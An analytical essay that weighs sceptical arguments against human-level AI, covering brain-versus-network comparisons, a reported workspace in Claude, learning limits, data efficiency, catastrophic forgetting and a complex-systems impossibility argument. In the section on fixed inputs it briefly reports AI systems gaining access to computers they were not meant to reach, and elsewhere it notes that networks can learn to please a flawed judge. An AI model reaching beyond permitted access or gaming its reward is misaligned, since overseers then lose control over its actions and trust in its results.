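Another method, representational similarity analysis, compares brains and networks without fitting a map from one to the other. Researchers measure how much the brain's responses differ for every pair of sentences, do the same for the network, and check whether the two sets of differences agree. Ren, Jin and colleagues (2024) used this method in *Do Large Language Models Mirror Cognitive Language Processing?* to compare 23 language models with fMRI recordings. Similarity rose with model size and the amount of training data, and further training to follow human preferences also raised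 it.

A high score on either method shows that the network's activity contains information that varies with the brain's activity. The two may still produce that information in different ways or use it for different purposes. For example, long sentences could raise activity in both a brain and a network for different reasons, and the scores would go up. A researcher has to rule out such simpler explanations before attributing a score to shared processing.

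### Vision networks grew more accurate and less like the brain

In the best-known early result, from 2014, Daniel Yamins and colleagues showed monkeys pictures of objects and recorded from the inferotemporal cortex, a late stage in the brain's object-recognition pathway. They then used a network trained only to recognise objects to predict the recordings. It captured about half of the explainable variation, and networks that recognised objects more accurately also tended to predict the neurons better. The recognition task itself therefore seemed to push the network towards the brain's solution.

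Brain-Score, a public ranking that Martin Schrimpf and colleagues launched in 2018, made this kind of comparison routine. It scored networks on how well they predicted the activity of neurons in two areas of the monkey visual cortex and on how closely their mistakes matched people's. Networks that labelled photographs more accurately tended to score higher, but this link weakened among networks that labelled more than about 70% correctly.

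Drew Linsley, Thomas Serre and colleagues reported in *Performance-Optimized Deep Neural Networks Are Evolving Into Worse Models of Inferotemporal Visual Cortex* (2023) that the link had since reversed. They found that the more accurately networks labelled photographs, the worse they predicted the activity of inferotemporal neurons, because the networks had come to rely on different features of the pictures than the neurons did. This is good evidence that better performance doesn't automatically make a network more like a brain. It is weaker evidence that networks can't be like brains, because the same researchers reversed the trend by training networks to use the parts of a picture that people use.

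In *Deep Problems with Neural Network Models of Human Vision* (2022), Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues object to judging networks by how well they predict brain responses. Most studies that do this use ordinary photographs, where many properties occur together. A cat has both a cat's shape and a cat's fur, so a network that recognises fur could predict the responses of a brain that recognises shape. To tell which property matters, experimenters have to vary one while holding the other fixed, as psychologists have done for decades. Bowers and colleagues argue that networks explain very few of the findings from such experiments.

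Robert Geirhos and colleagues made pictures that combined the shape of one thing with the texture of another, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. People nearly always said "cat", while the standard networks of 2018 mostly chose "elephant". But by 2023 a much larger network from Google went by shape in 87% of such pictures, compared with about 96% for people. The bias towards texture was specific to the earlier networks and their training, so a sceptic can't treat it as a permanent difference between networks and brains.

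Newer work on monkeys shows how much the early networks had left unexplained. Benjamin Cowley of Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory and his colleagues recorded from the visual cortex of macaques and trained large networks directly on the neurons' responses. These networks outperformed competing models by more than 30%, and the team then shrank them to about a thousandth of their size (Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, 2026). The small networks break a picture down into edges and colours and then combine these in different ways, and some of the neurons they model respond especially to dots. The work shows that a fairly small set of artificial neurons can describe what these living ones respond to. It is no evidence that training on a task makes a network brain-like, because Cowley's team fitted the networks to the brain.

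A similar dispute concerns navigation. Grid cells, in a part of the brain near the hippocampus, fire when an animal reaches regularly spaced places. Several groups trained networks to keep track of their position and reported that some artificial neurons developed the same pattern, which suggested that grid cells are a natural solution to the problem. Rylan Schaeffer, Mikail Khona and Ila Fiete tested this in *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience* (2022) by training networks under a wide range of settings. Most learned to track position, but few developed grids. Much of the resemblance came from particular choices by the researchers, above all how they encoded the position that the network had to output.

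### What language scores measure

In 2021 Schrimpf and colleagues compared 43 models with three sets of brain recordings from people reading or listening. GPT2-XL, an OpenAI model with about 1.5 billion weights, matched the recordings best, and on one dataset it accounted for all of the explainable variance. Because the model was trained only to predict the next word, the researchers suggested that the brain's language system may also predict the next word. Even models with random weights scored well, which led to speculation that the transformer's design is brain-like.

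Feghhi and colleagues reanalysed the same recordings, concentrating on the dataset with the perfect score, which comes from two fMRI experiments. In one, nine people read 96 passages of four sentences each. In the other, six people read 72 passages of three or four sentences. The sentences stayed on the screen for four seconds each, and the scanner took one image after each one.

The main problem was that earlier studies assigned sentences at random to a fitting set or a testing set, so neighbouring sentences from one passage often ended up in different sets. Brain activity measured by fMRI changes slowly, which makes neighbouring scans similar whatever the sentences mean. A model can then score well just by linking a test sentence to its neighbours.

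To see how much this mattered, the researchers built a model that contained no language and recorded only which sentences were near each other in the same passage. Under the random division, it beat GPT2-XL in both experiments, and it accounted for 81.5% of what GPT2-XL explained in the first and 62.7% in the second. GPT2-XL's early and late layers matched the brain best under the random division, but its middle layers matched best when whole passages were kept together.

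GPT2-XL still predicted some brain activity after this correction. The researchers then tested how much of it simple properties of the text could predict, adding them one after another. The table gives the R² scores, averaged over participants without adjusting for noise.

| Used to predict the scans | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL alone | 0.0315 | 0.0371 |
| Position and length of the sentence | 0.0134 | 0.0314 |
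| The same, plus the meanings of individual words | 0.0248 | 0.0395 |
| The same, plus word senses and sentence structure | 0.0268 | 0.0425 |
| The same, plus GPT2-XL | 0.0319 | 0.0449 |

In the second experiment, a sentence's position and length, combined with the meanings of its words, did better than GPT2-XL. After all the simpler features were included, GPT2-XL added only 0.0051 in the first experiment and 0.0024 in the second.

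Untrained models scored as they did largely because their activity reflects sentence length and word position. A common step in a transformer turns numbers that average zero into numbers that average slightly more than zero, so adding up the activity over a sentence gives a larger total for a longer sentence, even if every weight is random. Random models also encode each word's position in the text. Length and position accounted for 98.4% of what the untrained GPT2-XL explained in the first experiment and 100% in the second, so its scores are not evidence that the transformer's design is brain-like.

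The evidence from the other two datasets was no stronger. In one, five patients with electrodes on the brain read 52 eight-word sentences, and the position of each word in its sentence accounted for about 82% of what GPT2-XL explained. In the other, people listened to stories, and GPT2-XL did no better than chance. Hadidi and colleagues (2025) extended the criticism in *Illusions of Alignment Between Large Language Models and Brains Emerge From Fragile Methods and Overlooked Confounds*, showing that seemingly minor choices of method can change the apparent link between predicting words well and matching the brain.

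These results refute a particular argument for resemblance, but they don't show that language models and brains have nothing in common. Both still share the meanings of individual words, which are hardly superficial. The researchers represented these meanings with numbers computed from large amounts of text, as a language model does. The feature for sentence structure also came from GPT2-XL's own activity, averaged over sentences of the same form, so the table credits the controls with something the model had learned. And a single scan per sentence couldn't show how either the brain or the model combines words as the sentence unfolds. Feghhi and colleagues say that the gap between simple and complex features may be much larger in datasets with many hours of recording per person.

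*Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts* (2026) used brain recordings of people listening to stories in Mandarin, English and French. In all three languages, transformers predicted activity across a wide network of brain regions. If brains and models shared a method based on prediction or compression, one would expect how surprising each word was, or how far each layer compressed its information, to explain which layers matched the brain best. Neither did. The paper concludes that the match is more robust than people had thought but is weaker evidence of shared mechanisms.

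*When Language Models Lose Their Mind* (2026) describes language models trained to predict brain activity badly while still predicting words well. They became worse at other language tasks, especially those involving meaning and syntax, and the paper concludes that a match with the brain is necessary for linguistic competence. That conclusion seems too strong, because if brains and models share mainly information about meaning, training a model to stop matching the brain will remove some of that information, and any system would do worse without it. The experiment does suggest that the shared information matters to the model's performance, which a score for how well the model predicts brain activity can't establish on its own.

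### A workspace that nobody designed

Brain scores compare a network's activity with a brain's. Researchers can also examine whether a network organises its information as a brain does, and change its activity to see what happens. In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported a resemblance of this kind in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*.

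The hypothesis comes from global workspace theory, which the psychologist Bernard Baars proposed in the 1980s. According to the theory, the brain has many specialised processors that work in parallel and mostly on their own. At any moment, a small amount of information enters a shared workspace, where all of them can use it. People can put this information into words, keep it in mind and reason with it, while processes such as controlling posture run without the workspace.

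Gurnee and colleagues looked for something similar in Claude Sonnet 4.5. For each token it reads, a transformer keeps a long list of numbers that every layer reads and updates. The researchers calculated how a small change to the list in a middle layer would alter the final layer's list, both at that token and at later ones. A table of slopes, called a Jacobian, describes the effect, and they averaged it over a thousand texts:

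J = average of (change in the final layer's list / change in the middle layer's list)

Multiplying J by the table that converts the final list into a score for every word gives each word its own direction in the middle layer. Activity in that direction makes the model more likely, on average, to use that word at some point. Averaging picks out the words the model is generally ready to use, rather than effects specific to one text. The researchers call activity made up of a few of these directions the "J-space".

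The researchers had selected this activity, the J-space, only because the model could put it into words, but it also behaved like a workspace in other ways. *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (Dehaene and Naccache, 2026) describes an experiment in which Claude read a Spanish passage and the researchers replaced the direction for "Spanish" with the one for "French". When asked what language the passage was in, Claude answered French, and when asked for the country's currency before the euro, it gave the franc instead of the peseta. But when it continued the text, it still wrote in Spanish. So Claude relied on the J-space to answer questions about the passage, but not to continue it fluently in the right language.

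Other tests showed the same division. When the researchers told Claude to work out 3² − 2 while writing an unrelated sentence, 9 and then 7 appeared in the J-space but not in the text. Removing the strongest J-space activity left most basic abilities intact but impaired tasks that need flexible reasoning. In another test, Claude read a passage about croissants and the Louvre and had to name either the country the passage implied or a different one. Removing the direction for France from the early workspace layers barely affected Claude's ability to name France, but made Claude about five times as likely to name France when told to name a different country.

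This is better evidence than a brain score in one respect, because the researchers changed one thing and watched what followed, as Bowers and colleagues had demanded of work on vision. Accidental correlations, such as those with sentence length, therefore can't explain the results. The evidence is also less direct, because the researchers compared Claude with a theory of the brain rather than with brain recordings, and not all neuroscientists accept that theory. If it is wrong, Claude may have a workspace that people lack. But it is much less controversial that people can report and reason with only part of what their brains process, and Claude resembles them in that respect whether or not the theory is right.

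The people who assessed the finding were not entirely detached from it either. Anthropic studied its own model and, according to its *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, invited outside experts to comment. Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache helped develop the neuronal version of the theory, so the result favours their own work, and Dehaene used a Claude model to help with the first draft. They did propose tests that the theory could have failed. In the brain, information enters the workspace suddenly, and either fully or not at all. Further analysis found that early layers of Claude represented both readings of ambiguous evidence, and that the J-space then switched quickly to one of them.

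The match in capacity is looser. The J-space can hold about 25 active concepts, while most estimates put human working memory at three or four items. Many of those concepts overlap, and grouping them leaves about six separate ideas. Keeping a concept active during arithmetic made Claude's performance only moderately worse. Dehaene and Naccache consider it unclear whether Claude's limits are like a person's.

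Gurnee and colleagues also list differences that remain however the parts are grouped. Loops between brain regions keep the human workspace active, whereas a transformer passes each token through its layers once, in one direction. Its successive layers, and the use of each new word as input for the next, partly serve the same function. The brain probably has specialised cells with long fibres for its workspace, while Claude's J-space is spread over ordinary artificial neurons that also carry other information. A conversation also doesn't change Claude's weights. They therefore claim that Claude has many of the workspace's functions but only some of its architecture. They add that their method captures the workspace only approximately, because it mainly finds concepts that a single token can express.

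It is uncertain why a language model would develop a workspace. Dehaene and Naccache suggest that brains and machines may converge on a workspace as a general solution for flexible reasoning, because it makes the result of one process available to many others. But language models learn from text in which people express the thoughts they can report, so the model could have picked up part of the pattern from its training data. Finding a workspace in a system trained on something other than human language would help decide between these explanations.

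### Is "surface" the right word?

Today's language models have become less like the brain in overall structure, and their better-supported resemblances to it are in what they learn. This is nearly the opposite of what the word "surface" suggests, which is a machine that looks like a brain from outside but differs within. The resemblances include the information about word meanings that lets the models predict brain scans, and the division in Claude between reportable and automatic processing. The evidence for that division comes from a single team so far and needs independent confirmation.

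Controlled tests have not supported several larger claims of resemblance. High scores on the best-known language datasets don't show that a model understands a sentence by the same steps as a person, and the scores of untrained models aren't evidence in favour of the transformer. Vision networks have not kept becoming more like the visual cortex as their accuracy has improved, and training networks to navigate doesn't reliably produce grid cells.

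The first premise of the argument from the brain, that AI copies only the brain's surface, accurately describes how engineers design networks but is too strong as a description of what training produces. "Partial" would be a more accurate word than "surface". A sceptic can instead claim that AI lacks particular features of the brain, such as its sustained loops of activity and its ability to change with every experience. That claim is much easier to defend, but the sceptic must still show that general intelligence depends on those features.

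## Limits said to follow from how networks learn

Some sceptics argue that the way networks learn limits them, whatever a finished network may share with a brain. Sublime, who uses "AGI" to mean superintelligence, gives the fullest version. First, engineers fix a network's inputs and outputs before training, which limits what it can ever deal with. Second, a network can learn only tasks whose success a differentiable function can measure. Third, the gain from training shrinks to zero as the training data grow, so a system that trains itself can't become ever more intelligent. He expects deep learning to dominate AI for decades and applies these limits to most future systems as well as present ones.

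### Fixed inputs and outputs

A network's first and last layers handle only numbers in a set format, and Sublime writes that engineers who change either layer must restart training from scratch. His best example of the resulting rigidity is AlphaStar, a 2019 program from Google's AI lab DeepMind that played the video game StarCraft II. It beat leading players, but at first it could play only one of the game's three races and only on maps it knew, whereas even weak human players can cope with a new map.

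The shape of AlphaStar's layers doesn't explain its rigidity. A new map can enter through the same input layer as an old one, and DeepMind later trained versions for all three races. Developers can also avoid starting from scratch. In 2022 DeepMind built Flamingo by connecting a trained image network to a trained language model. It froze the weights of both and trained only the new layers that connected them. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) describes a small model of the same design, also with a frozen image network.

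By 2025, widely used AI systems accepted text, images and sound. Their output layers are as fixed as Sublime says, but text is a very general format. A language model's last layer scores every token in its vocabulary. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a 100-token reply can take 10⁵⁰⁰ forms, some of which are commands to other software. When another program carries out these commands, the model can search the web, edit files or operate a robot with no change to its layers. Sublime also worries about words missing from the vocabulary. Modern systems split unfamiliar words into pieces, and Edman and Fraser (2026), in *Qwenfant*, trained a model that reads English and Dutch one letter at a time.

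People have fixed inputs too. Nobody can see radio waves, so astronomers build telescopes that turn them into pictures.

Sublime argues that because a neural network's interface is fixed, it is "absolutely impossible" for one to escape as AIs do in fiction, by connecting to systems it was not supposed to connect to. In 2026, AI laboratories reported that their systems had gained access to computers they were not supposed to reach.

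### Learning when nobody knows the best answer

Gradient descent follows the slope of the function that measures success, so that function has to be differentiable. Sublime asks how anyone could write such a function for a game move or a conversation when nobody knows the best answer. He adds that training may stop at a local minimum, a setting that every small change makes worse even though a better one exists elsewhere. He also sees no place for hard rules in this kind of learning.

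Reinforcement learning gets round the first difficulty. The network gives each possible action a probability, tries one, and receives a reward. The probabilities have to be differentiable, but the reward can be any number, such as 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. Suppose a network with a single weight w picks the winning one of two moves with probability:

p = 1 / (1 + e⁻ʷ)

At w = 0, the learner picks the winning move with probability p = 0.5. Its average reward is also p, and the slope of p with respect to w is p(1 − p) = 0.25. Increasing w by four times the slope brings w to 1 and p to 0.73. This calculation doesn't involve differentiating the rules of the game. In practice the winning move isn't known in advance, so the learner estimates the slope from the results of many games.

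The same method works with vaguer goals. Charpentier and colleagues report on a small model that learned by completing stories. A larger model scored each attempt for coherence, readability and creativity, and those scores supplied the reward. The weakness is the judge, because a network can learn to produce whatever a bad judge scores highly. Go and formal mathematics have reliable judges, but advice whose results appear ten years later doesn't, so this part of Sublime's objection still has force.

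A local minimum matters only if it leaves the system worse than a person, and the Go programs show that it doesn't have to. These programs also had hard rules. As Sublime explains, DeepMind's AlphaGo combined its network with a search through possible moves, and that search follows the rules of Go exactly.

### A learning gain that falls to zero

For the last step, Sublime pictures all the problems in a domain as a line. The training examples cover part of the line, and the part the trained system can handle may be smaller or larger. He compares the two using a quantity, L. It is negative if the system fails even on its own examples, zero if it handles those examples and nothing else, and positive "if the algorithm shows generalization capabilities after its training".

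L depends on the complexity of the problem (C_X), the complexity of the model (C_A), and the supply of examples measured against each of these (S_X and S_A). Sublime lists the following properties:

- ∂L/∂C_X ≤ 0, so a more complex problem never raises L;
- ∂L/∂S_X ≥ 0 and ∂L/∂S_A ≥ 0, so more examples never lower L;
- L → 0 as S_X → ∞ or S_A → ∞, so L approaches zero as the examples grow without limit.

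He infers from the last property that repeated rounds of self-training bring smaller and smaller improvements and finally none.

As printed, these properties contradict his definition. If more examples never lower L, then L can reach zero only from below, because it could never fall back from a positive value such as 0.2. So L could never be positive, and no system could generalise, although he says many do. The obvious fix is to let L rise at first and fall later.

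The repaired version still doesn't support his conclusion, because L measures how far the system's ability extends beyond the examples, not its total ability. Let s be the share of a domain that the examples cover, and let a be the share that the trained system can handle. On the simplest reading, L = a − s.

| Examples cover (s) | System handles (a) | L |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 0 |
| 10% | 60% | 0.5 |
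| 90% | 100% | 0.1 |
| 100% | 100% | 0 |

The first and last rows have the same L, even though one system has only memorised a few cases and the other is perfect. Because a can't exceed 100%, L falls to zero as the examples come to cover the whole domain, however good the system is.

AlphaGo Zero, which appears in Sublime's own table, is a good test case. DeepMind presented the program in 2017, and it learned Go entirely by playing against itself. By his account, it reached a decent level in three days, and after 40 days no person or earlier program could compete with it. He puts its training at 196 million games of 150 to 350 moves, which comes to at most 7 × 10¹⁰ positions. Go has about 2 × 10¹⁷⁰ legal positions, so the program saw almost none of them in training and still played better than any human.

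The network's progress may well have slowed towards the end of training, but a learner that slows down can level off at any score. If the first round of training adds 40 points and each later round adds half as much as the last, the total approaches 80. After two rounds the network has 60 points, which already puts it ahead of a person who scores 50.

Self-training worked so well in Go because a computer could generate any number of games and tell who had won each. Most of medicine and politics has nothing comparable, which is a better reason than L to doubt that self-training alone will produce superhuman ability at everything.

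Sublime accepts that a new architecture could escape the limit, but argues that it would have to restart from the first phase of training. Developers do this regularly, at great expense, and they don't have to train the new network on the same material. Edman and Fraser trained theirs partly on text that an existing language model had shortened and translated.

### Words heard and words read

AlphaGo Zero supports a different complaint much better, which is that networks need far more data than people to reach a given level of skill. Sublime calculates that a person would need 44,750 years to play its training games at two hours each, while human champions need only a few decades. This gap in sample efficiency is one of the two differences from human learning with the strongest evidence.

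Language allows a more careful comparison. *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning* (Frank, 2026) estimates that a child hears 100,000 to 1 million words a month, and no more than about 30 to 40 million by the age of three. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) uses a figure of about 100 million by age 13, with a range of 50 to 200 million, while *Once Upon a Time* (2025) estimates 100 million to 1 billion. Chinchilla, a DeepMind language model from 2022, trained on 1.4 trillion words, according to BabyLM, a yearly contest in training language models on small amounts of text. That is 14,000 times the figure of 100 million for a 13-year-old and 1,400 times the highest estimate, and later models have used more.

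These ratios don't compare like with like. A child also sees and handles things and gets answers from other people, none of which the word count includes. A large language model, meanwhile, learns dozens of languages, several programming languages and a good deal of law and medicine, so part of the extra text goes toward a breadth of knowledge that no child has.

BabyLM removes the second problem by limiting the text. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) limits one track to 100 million words and another to 10 million, and entrants may go through their text at most ten times. One test, BLiMP, uses pairs of slightly different sentences and checks whether the model gives the grammatical one a higher probability, so guessing would score 50%.

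Neural networks can learn a good deal of grammar from a small amount of text. *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026) reports that the best English score on the 2026 leaderboard for BLiMP, a grammar test, was 80.75% in early May, from a model trained on about 100 million words. *Reading Without a Reader* reports 80.5% for a model with 410 million weights after about 230 billion words. The leaderboard model did as well with about 2,300 times less text, or 230 times less counting its ten readings of that text. The comparison is rough, because the two teams may have run the test differently and the larger training run may have reached most of its score early. Even so, much of the gap in the text needed to learn grammar seems to come from ordinary training methods rather than anything inherent in neural networks.

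Knowledge of the world is another matter. *Baby Scale* (2026) describes models trained on transcripts of what individual children heard. They improved acceptably on grammar as the text grew, but more slowly on meaning and world knowledge than models trained on synthetic text. In the 10-million-word track, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Efficient Language Modeling*, compared leading entries as of 8 September. On questions about everyday physical actions these scored 36 to 41%, when guessing would give 37.5%. On keeping track of where objects had moved they scored 17 to 29%. The team's own model had the highest overall score, 42.25, an average of nine quite different measures. (An AI system called Qiushi Engine did the research, and the result is the team's own report.)

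Better design helps, though not dramatically so far. Brasoveanu, Takmaz and Dotlačil (2026), in *Relational Attention for Data-Efficient Language Modeling*, started from the finding that seven-month-old infants can learn a pattern such as ABA from a few examples and recognise it in new syllables. They used part of a transformer to pass on how words relate to each other, separately from what each word is like. This helped most with sentence structure, and their best model ranked sixth of 55 in the 100-million-word track. In the new multilingual track, Edman and Fraser led when they submitted, with 52.4 against 45.9 for the organisers' own model. On the public tests, their biggest gain came from joining short snippets of text into longer passages, which raised the average from 39.5 to 45.8. Shortening and translating the text added another 2.7 points, but the model that shortened and translated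 it had trained on far more words than any child hears.

The 2025 results give reason not to expect quick progress. Charpentier and colleagues found that some entries matched a Llama model with 70 billion weights on grammar, but all fell short of people on a set of language-understanding tasks. None of the new entries in the 100-million-word track beat the previous year's winning method on average. The models also couldn't reliably learn from examples in a prompt. In earlier research, the mechanism behind that ability appeared only after training on 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, roughly equivalent to the words heard in 20 to 40 childhoods.

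Frank's study suggests what children do differently. He analysed parents' reports on the vocabulary of 1,841 children aged 8 to 36 months who were learning English, Norwegian or Japanese. In his model, the odds that a child says a given word grow with age t as:

odds = constant × t^κ

If every month of listening counted equally, κ would be 1, and doubling a child's age would double the odds that the child says a given word. Frank estimated κ at between 10.6 and 13.3. With κ = 11, doubling the age multiplies the odds by about 2,000, so a word that a child has a 1 in 1,000 chance of saying at 12 months has about a 2 in 3 chance at 24 months. A toddler may hear "book" thousands of times before saying it, while a preschooler can hear "ibex" a few times at the zoo and repeat it the next day. Frank then trained GPT-2-style models on up to 24 million words of speech to children, and their κ stayed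 around 1.

Frank suggests that the acceleration occurs because children's memory and processing speed mature, and because they use words they already know to work out new ones. His evidence is a statistical fit to parents' reports, and part of the acceleration may reflect better control of speech. GPT-2 is also small and old by the standards of 2026. But the finding is consistent with the others and describes a real shortcoming of standard training.

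How much poor sample efficiency matters depends on the task. Where data are plentiful or a computer can generate them, it makes training slower and more expensive, but AlphaGo Zero still became superhuman at Go. It is a more serious obstacle where examples are few and expensive, as in treating a rare disease, and a sceptic can reasonably predict that present methods will lag there. But children already learn more efficiently than these methods do, so a lag on some tasks is no reason to think that a more efficient learner is impossible.

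### Why new training overwrites old knowledge

The other well-supported difference is continual learning, the ability to learn new things during use without losing what was learned before. Sublime's requirements for AGI include a similar ability, remembering earlier problems and solutions to avoid repeating mistakes. Developers freeze a language model's weights before release partly because further training can damage what the model has already learned.

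For example, suppose a unit computes w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, with both weights at 0.5. It has already learned to return 1 when both inputs are 1. The new task is to return 0 when the first input is 1 and the second is 0. Gradient descent on the new task alone moves w₁ from 0.5 to 0 and leaves w₂ unchanged, because the second input is 0. The unit now does the new task correctly, but on the old one it returns 0.5 instead of 1.

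Weights of 0 and 1 would have solved both tasks, so the unit had enough capacity. It lost the old answer because training on the new examples did not correct errors on the old task. If training alternates between the two tasks, gradient descent finds weights that solve both. Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen described this problem, known as catastrophic forgetting, in 1989, when a network that had learned to add one to other numbers lost much of that skill while learning to add two.

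Mixing old examples with new ones is called replay, and brains may do something similar. In 1995 James McClelland and colleagues proposed that the hippocampus stores new experiences quickly and then replays them to the cortex, which absorbs them slowly alongside older memories.

Developers of language models mostly work around the problem. A model can use anything in its context window, the text it is currently processing, so a user can teach it a new word or a company's rules without changing the weights. The model loses what it was taught once that text is gone. For a longer memory, the system can save notes in files or a database and retrieve the relevant ones later. This works well for facts but less well for skills that are hard to put into words, and it fails whenever the system doesn't find the right note. Every so often the developer trains the model further or builds a new one, with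 old material mixed in. This updates the weights themselves but takes a great deal of computing.

Researchers in 2026 are trying to make the weights themselves safe to update. The methods cited in *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026) include replay on a schedule modelled on human forgetting, updates confined to directions that earlier tasks don't use, and memory modules that keep learning while the system runs. Replay can be impractical because the old training data may no longer be available. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) considers replay that the model generates itself. In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, a January 2026 paper cited in *LLM Evolution as an Industry-Scale Ecosystem* (2026), a model with worked examples in its prompt teaches the same model to manage without them.

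Besides forgetting old tasks, networks can gradually lose the ability to learn new ones. Shibhansh Dohare, Richard Sutton and colleagues showed this in *Nature* in 2024 with networks trained on a long series of tasks. They prevented the loss by resetting a few little-used units at regular intervals.

Yang and colleagues found that damage to a model's skills can go unnoticed. In some of their controlled tasks, a model regained its performance on familiar items after further training but could no longer apply the same skill to new ones. They also tested a method that teaches selected new relations while keeping the model's predictions on ordinary text stable. It did better than ordinary continued training in both trials, although their overall contest score rose only from 42.02 to 42.25.

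Researchers have known about catastrophic forgetting since 1989 and still have no general cure, which is a fair reason for a sceptic not to expect one soon. Because of forgetting, present systems should be weakest at work such as a job that takes a person months to learn and that the person can't fully explain. But developers can still add new knowledge by retraining a system periodically, although the knowledge arrives later and costs more to add. To rule out superintelligence on these grounds, a sceptic would have to show that some essential task can't wait for the next retraining or be done with the help of notes, and that no better method will appear.

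### Could a brain use backpropagation?

If brains learn more efficiently than networks, they may use a different method. Francis Crick argued in 1989 that backpropagation was biologically unrealistic. Backpropagation sends errors backwards through the same weights that carry the signal forwards. A synapse transmits mainly in one direction, and nobody knows how a separate return path could learn the strength of every forward connection.

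The return path doesn't need exact copies of the forward weights. In 2016 Timothy Lillicrap and colleagues trained networks whose return connections had fixed random weights. The networks still learned, because the forward weights gradually adjusted to suit the random ones, but the method did poorly on harder image tasks. In *Backpropagation and the brain* (2020), Lillicrap, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues proposed that the cortex might approximate backpropagation through its many feedback connections. Feedback would shift a neuron's activity towards a better answer, and the size of the shift would determine how the synapses change. The proposal is plausible, but there is still little direct evidence for it in living brains.

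In backpropagation, the weights change first and the activity changes as a result. Yuhang Song, Rafal Bogacz and colleagues suggested in 2024 that in the brain, neurons first settle into the activity that would fit the correct answer, and the synapses then change to preserve it. Simulated networks that followed this rule needed fewer examples than networks trained by backpropagation, and they lost less of an old task while learning a new one. The rule is slow on ordinary computers because the network has to settle before every update, and the researchers tested it on networks much smaller than today's language models.

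## The argument that minds are complex systems no model can capture

In *Why machines will still not rule the world*, Landgrebe and Smith (2026) argue that no method will ever produce a machine with human intelligence, because the obstacle is mathematical. Better training methods might one day overcome the weaknesses of present networks, but on this argument they would still not produce human intelligence. Jobst Landgrebe founded the German AI company Cognotekt, and Barry Smith is a philosopher at the University at Buffalo. They made the full case in a 2022 book, *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (second edition 2025). They define AGI as machine intelligence equal to or greater than a human's, so if their argument works, it also rules out superintelligence.

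### Programs, models and complex systems

The argument has three premises:

1. A computer executes algorithms, and every algorithm implements a mathematical model.
2. Nobody can obtain an adequate mathematical model of a complex system.
3. Human intelligence is the product of a complex system, the human organism in its natural and social surroundings.

Landgrebe and Smith therefore conclude that no program can reproduce human intelligence. Faster hardware wouldn't help, they argue, because there would still be no adequate model to run on it. Their argument doesn't appeal to an immaterial soul, since they hold a version of strict materialism.

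By "complex" they mean something other than "complicated". They contrast complex systems with "logic systems", whose behaviour explicit equations can capture. A complex system has these properties:

- it evolves, so its parts and their behaviour change over time;
- its parts interact, and what one does depends on the others;
- several physical forces act in it at once ("force overlay");
- energy keeps flowing through it, so it never settles into equilibrium;
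- its behaviour depends on context;
- it has no stable phase space, meaning no fixed set of states that it could be in.

They add that such systems are non-ergodic, and the formal part of the argument rests on that property.

The second premise allows for partial models. In *Why machines do not understand*, an earlier reply to a critic, Landgrebe and Smith (2023) compared what a machine can do to a weather forecast, which reproduces some features of the real weather. They now count language models as partial models too, good at producing mostly correct syntax, but deny that anyone could model all of human cognition this way.

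Partial models have already gone further than Landgrebe and Smith expected. In *There is no Artificial General Intelligence* (2019), they argued that AGI is impossible because it would need a mathematical model of human dialogue, and there can be no such model. In their 2022 book, they added that developers could not "even begin to collect" enough data to train a network whose replies would suit any conversation as a whole. ChatGPT was released the same year. Rapaport, a computer scientist at Smith's university, reviewed the book in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* (2023). He says that ChatGPT arguably gives such replies, although he denies that it understands them. This is a reason to doubt Landgrebe and Smith's judgement of where the limit of partial models lies, though it doesn't show that there is no limit.

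### A gamble that grows on average and ruins most players

A process is ergodic if the average over one long history equals the average over all possible histories. For a quantity X measured at T successive moments, this means:

(X₁ + X₂ + ... + X_T) / T → E[X] as T grows

E[X] is the average over all possible histories. In an ergodic process, the average along one long history equals E[X]. For example, rolling one die a million times gives the same average, about 3.5, as rolling a million dice once. In a non-ergodic process, the average along a single history may never settle, or it may settle on a value that depends on the history.

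Landgrebe and Smith illustrate this with a gamble that Peters, in *Ergodicity Economics*, uses to introduce the subject. A player tosses a fair coin again and again. Heads multiplies the player's wealth by 1.5, and tails multiplies it by 0.6. The average over all players grows by 5% a round, but a typical player loses about 5% a round:

average factor = ½ × 1.5 + ½ × 0.6 = 1.05

typical factor = √(1.5 × 0.6) = √0.9 ≈ 0.949

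Suppose each player starts with $100. After two rounds the four equally likely results are $225, $90, $90 and $36. They average $110.25, although three of the four are losses. After 100 rounds the average is about $13,150, but a player who has thrown 50 heads and 50 tails has 52 cents left. Only about one player in seven is ahead, and a few very lucky ones hold most of the money. Anyone who predicts their own fortune from the average over all players will probably be badly wrong.

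The gamble is nevertheless easy to model. Dividing each round's wealth by the previous round's always gives 1.5 or 0.6, so within a few dozen rounds an observer can work out the rules and predict both the growing average and the typical player's decline. Landgrebe and Smith acknowledge that the example is simpler than a real complex system, which they say lacks such recurrent patterns. But then prediction fails because the patterns are missing, and a non-ergodic process can still have patterns, as the gamble does.

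### From non-ergodic processes to distribution shift

Machine learning relies on past cases to predict future ones. Developers measure a system's average error on n known examples, where ℓ is the penalty for answering f(x) when the right answer is y:

measured error = [ℓ(f(x₁), y₁) + ... + ℓ(f(xₙ), yₙ)] / n

If a network mislabels 20 of 1,000 test pictures, its measured error is 2%. By statistical theory, this figure is probably close to the error on future pictures, provided that they come from the same distribution, meaning roughly the same kinds of cases in the same proportions. A network trained on summer photographs may do much worse on snowy ones. Researchers call this difference between the training data and the data encountered in use "distribution shift".

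Landgrebe and Smith argue that human intelligence and its environment are non-ergodic, so the situations a system encounters in use will always be distributed differently from its training data, and the guarantee never applies. They conclude that nobody can adequately sample the behaviour human intelligence generates, and that no machine can learn it.

The lack of a guarantee isn't enough to establish this conclusion. The theory states conditions under which learning is sure to work, but a system may still work when they don't hold. For example, most drivers who move from London to Rome manage to drive there safely, though no theorem guarantees it.

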